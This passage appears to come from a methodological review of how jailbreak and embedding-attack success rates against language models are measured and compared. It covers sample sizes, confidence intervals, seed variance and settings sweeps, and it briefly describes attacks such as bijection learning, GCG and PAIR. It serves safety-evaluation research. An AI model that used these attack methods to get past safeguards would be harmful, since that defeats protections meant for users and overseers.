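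Much of the variation in this example probably comes from mixing two measures. Using cumulative success for both attacks gives differences of −1.7, −1.5, −1.7 and −0.2 points, with an interval from about −2.4 to −0.1. The universal attack does slightly worse on every model. But all eight rates are above 97%, so the differences can't be large. The result also doesn't hold for smaller attacks. With one vector, the universal attack's cumulative rate on Llama 2 is 99.6%, compared with 89.4% for individual attacks.

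### When models count as a sample

To treat models as a sample, researchers need to define the population and choose models from it without regard to how well the attack works on them. For example, they could list every open-weight chat model released in a given year and pick 20 at random. Five fine-tuned versions of one base model provide less information than five unrelated models because they may share the same weakness, so the analysis should group models by family.

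The four models in the 2024 study don't meet this standard. Three of them began as the same pretrained Llama 2, and the fourth is a base model. LlamaGuard is a classifier, so it may not belong in a population of chat models. The interval from −31 to +34 is based on too few and too varied results to be used as an estimate for open-weight models as a whole.

Often a comparison is only about the models tested, not a wider population of models. A company choosing between three models, for example, wants to know about those three. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) and *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), which both study models that read images as well as text, estimate a separate effect for each model. They treat the prompts as a sample, and also the people who took part, because another group might have given different results.

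In the 2025 study, prompts varied far more than participants. The standard deviation between prompts was 1.92 on the log-odds scale, so a prompt one standard deviation easier than average had nearly seven times the odds of success. With variation that large, two papers that draw different subsets from one benchmark can get different success rates for the same attack and model.

Comparing every pair of models also makes it more likely that some differences will look significant by chance. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven models with 250 prompts each and found significant differences, at the 5% level, between 14 of the 21 pairs. Even if all seven had been equally vulnerable, about one pair would be expected to reach that level by chance. The paper didn't correct for this. A simple correction divides 5% by 21, which gives a threshold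 of about 0.24%. Mistral 7B's differences from Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B would still be significant, since both $p$-values were below 0.1%.

### How many requests are enough

Beyer and colleagues show how uncertain a typical result is. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the measured rate is 50%, but the 95% interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many requests. Common safety datasets have 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some papers use as few as 40.

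If two models have success rates near 50% and each is tested on a different set of 150 requests, the gap between them must be about 11 points to be distinguishable from chance. Testing both on the same requests can make smaller gaps detectable, because requests with the same outcome on both models don't contribute to the gap. Suppose Model E gives harmful answers to 75 of 150 requests and Model F to 60, a gap of 10 points. If we know only the totals, the margin of error is about 11 points and the result is inconclusive. If we also know that 20 requests succeeded only on E and 5 only on F, the margin falls to about 6 points and the gap is clear. Readers can't make this calculation when a paper publishes only totals.

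Rates near 0% or 100% need a suitable formula. The simplest one gives 100% a margin of zero, which can't be right for a small test. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences, uses Wilson intervals for this reason. When all $n$ requests succeed, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is

$$\frac{n}{n + 1.96^2}$$

If an attack succeeds in 520 out of 520 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate goes down to 99.3%. For 40 out of 40, it goes down to 91.2%, so an attack that scores 100% in a small study could still fail almost 9% of the time.

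None of these intervals includes variation between runs of the same attack, which can start from different random numbers. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, ran four text attacks with five random seeds each. In most of their setups, the success rate varied by up to 20 points between seeds, and in one it varied by 50. They recommend averaging over at least three seeds.

The ranking of the attacks stayed the same across seeds and when a response counted as harmful only if a judge labeled it harmful ten times in a row, although this stricter rule lowered success rates by 12 to 24 points. This suggests that rankings can hold even when success rates change, but the evidence is weak because the test set had only 10 prompts. Nguyen's group saw a ranking reverse when they changed the number of attempts, which changes what the success rate measures.

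### Reporting a range of settings

The success rate of an attack with adjustable settings depends on the settings used. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (May 2026), Maple, Kumar and Tapwal argue that papers should report results for every setting tried, along with two summary measures.

The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) compares the best setting with the average one:

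$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{Best ASR} - \text{Mean ASR}}{\text{Best ASR}}$$

It is 0 if all settings work equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage is the share of requests that succeed under at least one setting:

$$\text{UC} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \mathcal{S}(v)\right|}{|\mathcal{P}|}$$

Here $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of settings, $\mathcal{S}(v)$ is the set of requests that succeed under setting $v$, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the full set of requests.

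Maple and colleagues tested 36 settings of an attack called bijection learning on three models, using 100 HarmBench requests. The attack teaches the model a code within the prompt and then sends the request in that code. Because this is a text attack, the results aren't evidence about embedding attacks.

| Model | Best ASR (%) | Mean ASR (%) | VSM | Union Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 2.7 | 0.84 | 43 |
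| Qwen3 0.6B | 52 | 7.1 | 0.86 | 85 |
| Mistral 7B | 81 | 15.9 | 0.80 | 100 |

The setting that worked best on Mistral succeeded on 81% of requests there, 37% on Qwen3 and 1% on Llama 3.1. Using two teaching examples instead of one barely changed the success rate on Mistral, at 80%, but raised it to 17% on Llama 3.1. A study that used Mistral's best setting on every model would have made Llama 3.1 look almost immune to the attack.

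The two measures also have weaknesses. VSM depends heavily on which settings the researchers include. The settings in this test differed in how many letters the code left unchanged, and on all three models the attack succeeded most often when all 26 were unchanged, which means the request wasn't really in code. On Mistral, the six settings that left every letter unchanged give a VSM of 0.19, compared with 0.80 for all 36 settings. Adding settings that barely work makes an attack look more sensitive, even if no attacker would choose them. The results tables also omit the success rate without an attack, which matters more than usual here because the best version of the attack hardly disguises the request.

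Union Coverage measures cumulative success, so it grows as more settings are tried, and the judge's errors accumulate. This makes the 100% on Mistral look suspicious. The test set kept HarmBench's mix of categories, so about a quarter of its requests should concern copyright, and models rarely reproduce copyrighted text.

Maple and colleagues argue that the best ASR correctly describes the strongest single setting but leaves out the requests an attacker can gain by switching settings when one fails. This is their reply to what they consider the strongest objection, that the best ASR is the right figure to report because it shows what an attacker can achieve. They found gains from switching settings with PAIR too. On Mistral, its best combination of template and number of rounds reached 69%, and all nine combinations together reached 88%.

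For embedding attacks, the relevant settings would include the number of vectors, the step size and the starting point. The 2024 study gives separate results only for the number of vectors, though Schwinn and colleagues also tried different starting points and found that they made no considerable difference. On Vicuna, the universal attack's last-step rates with 1, 5 and 20 vectors give a VSM of 0.07. The preprint doesn't list which requests succeeded with each number of vectors, so readers can't calculate the Union Coverage.

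### What each way of reporting answers

| Figure reported | Question it answers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over models | How well does the attack work on average in a defined population of models? | Large differences cancel out |
| Worst case for each model | Can any known attack or setting break this model? | It rises with the number of attempts |
| Table with a row for each model | How do these particular models differ? | Readers may generalise from too few models |
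| Fixed settings | How does each model respond to one exact recipe? | The recipe may suit some models better |
| Settings tuned for each model, equal budget | How do the models fare against an attacker who adapts, with the same resources each time? | Tuning can overfit the test requests |

An average over several models can hide large differences between them. Using a Qwen3 judge, Nguyen and colleagues measured success rates of 30%, 32% and 50% for DeepInception on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3 8B, and 0%, 64% and 46% for AutoDAN. The two methods have almost the same average, 37.3% and 36.7%, even though AutoDAN failed on every request to Llama 2.

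A worst-case figure, which counts every request on which at least one attack succeeds, is the right measure for judging a claim that a model is secure. It is less useful for ranking models if some have faced more attacks than others.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. To measure toxic speech in Canada, for instance, researchers would need one definition of toxicity but different tests for English and French. Embedding attacks present a similar problem, because the same step size can be large relative to one model's embeddings and tiny relative to another's. Fixed settings are appropriate when researchers are studying the attack recipe itself, for example to isolate the effect of embedding scale.

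Tuning the attack for each model better measures how hard each model is to break, which is what most readers want to know. The limit on tuning should be the same for every model. If researchers try 40 settings on one model and 5 on another, the first has faced the stronger attack even if every run has the same number of steps. Hossain's group kept the search equal by giving every pairing of attack and model 40 trials.

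If researchers try 40 settings and report the best result, that result is partly luck. Suppose all 40 settings have a true success rate of 50%, and each gets a separate test on 100 requests. The highest measured rate would be about 61% on average. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the setting on one group of requests and reporting its success rate on another. Beyer's group propose a similar division for new datasets, with a small public set for development and the full benchmark for main claims.

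Researchers could make budgets equal by matching the number of optimisation steps, the total computation or the number of responses judged. Nguyen and colleagues note that the same number of responses can require very different amounts of computation. Which model looks safer can also depend on the size of the budget. Suppose an attack's success rate is 60% on Model G and 40% on Model H after 50 steps, but 70% on G and 95% on H after 200. Model H looks safer after 50 steps, and Model G looks safer after 200. A curve of success rate against budget would show both results.

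Beyer and colleagues also accept the reverse, fixing the success rate and comparing the effort needed to reach it. Schwinn and colleagues did this when they compared their universal embedding attack with fine-tuning on Llama 2. Fine-tuning reached a success rate of 88.8% after 50 steps, and the attack reached the same rate after 30. If neither the budget nor the success rate matches, the comparison is usually meaningful only when one method is better on every measure.

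### The case for lighter requirements

Beyer and colleagues set out the case against making these requirements too strict. Text attacks can need hundreds of thousands of passes through a model for each request, so larger datasets would slow the research and shut out groups with less computing power. Small tests let researchers try ideas quickly. Machine learning has also made rapid progress with flawed measures, including in image generation, where researchers have criticised the standard metrics for disagreeing with human perception.

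Small samples are also enough to show large effects. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), which tests attacks on models that read images, used 100 cases per model. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the new attack convincingly beat an older one, succeeding 64% of the time (interval 54.2% to 72.7%) against 20% (interval 13.3% to 28.9%). On Gemini 3.5 Flash, another version of the new attack succeeded 85% of the time and the older one 84%, and the paper advises caution about such a small margin.

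The first stage of the circuit-breaker re-test also had a large effect, raising the success rate on Llama 3 from 9.6% to 51.7%. Even with only 50 requests in each test, that gap would be about five standard errors, so requiring 500 requests would have added little to the finding. But a small sample is enough only if the comparison is sound, and more requests wouldn't make a result based on one response comparable with one based on 392.

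Beyer and colleagues argue that testing on a small subset of requests can increase the total amount of computation, even though it saves computation for the group that does it. When each group chooses its own subset, later researchers have to rerun every earlier method on their own subset before they can compare results.

Maple and colleagues ask researchers to report all the settings they tested, which need not include every possible setting. Researchers have often already tried several settings in order to choose one, so publishing the rest takes little extra work.

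A group with enough compute for one standard GCG run on a model also has enough to tune an embedding attack for it. With its default settings, GCG needs about 25.6 million forward passes for 100 requests. Tuning the 2024 embedding attack on 100 requests with 40 trials, using 200 steps and 20 replies of 100 tokens for each request, would take the equivalent of about 10 million, if a gradient step takes as much compute as three forward passes.
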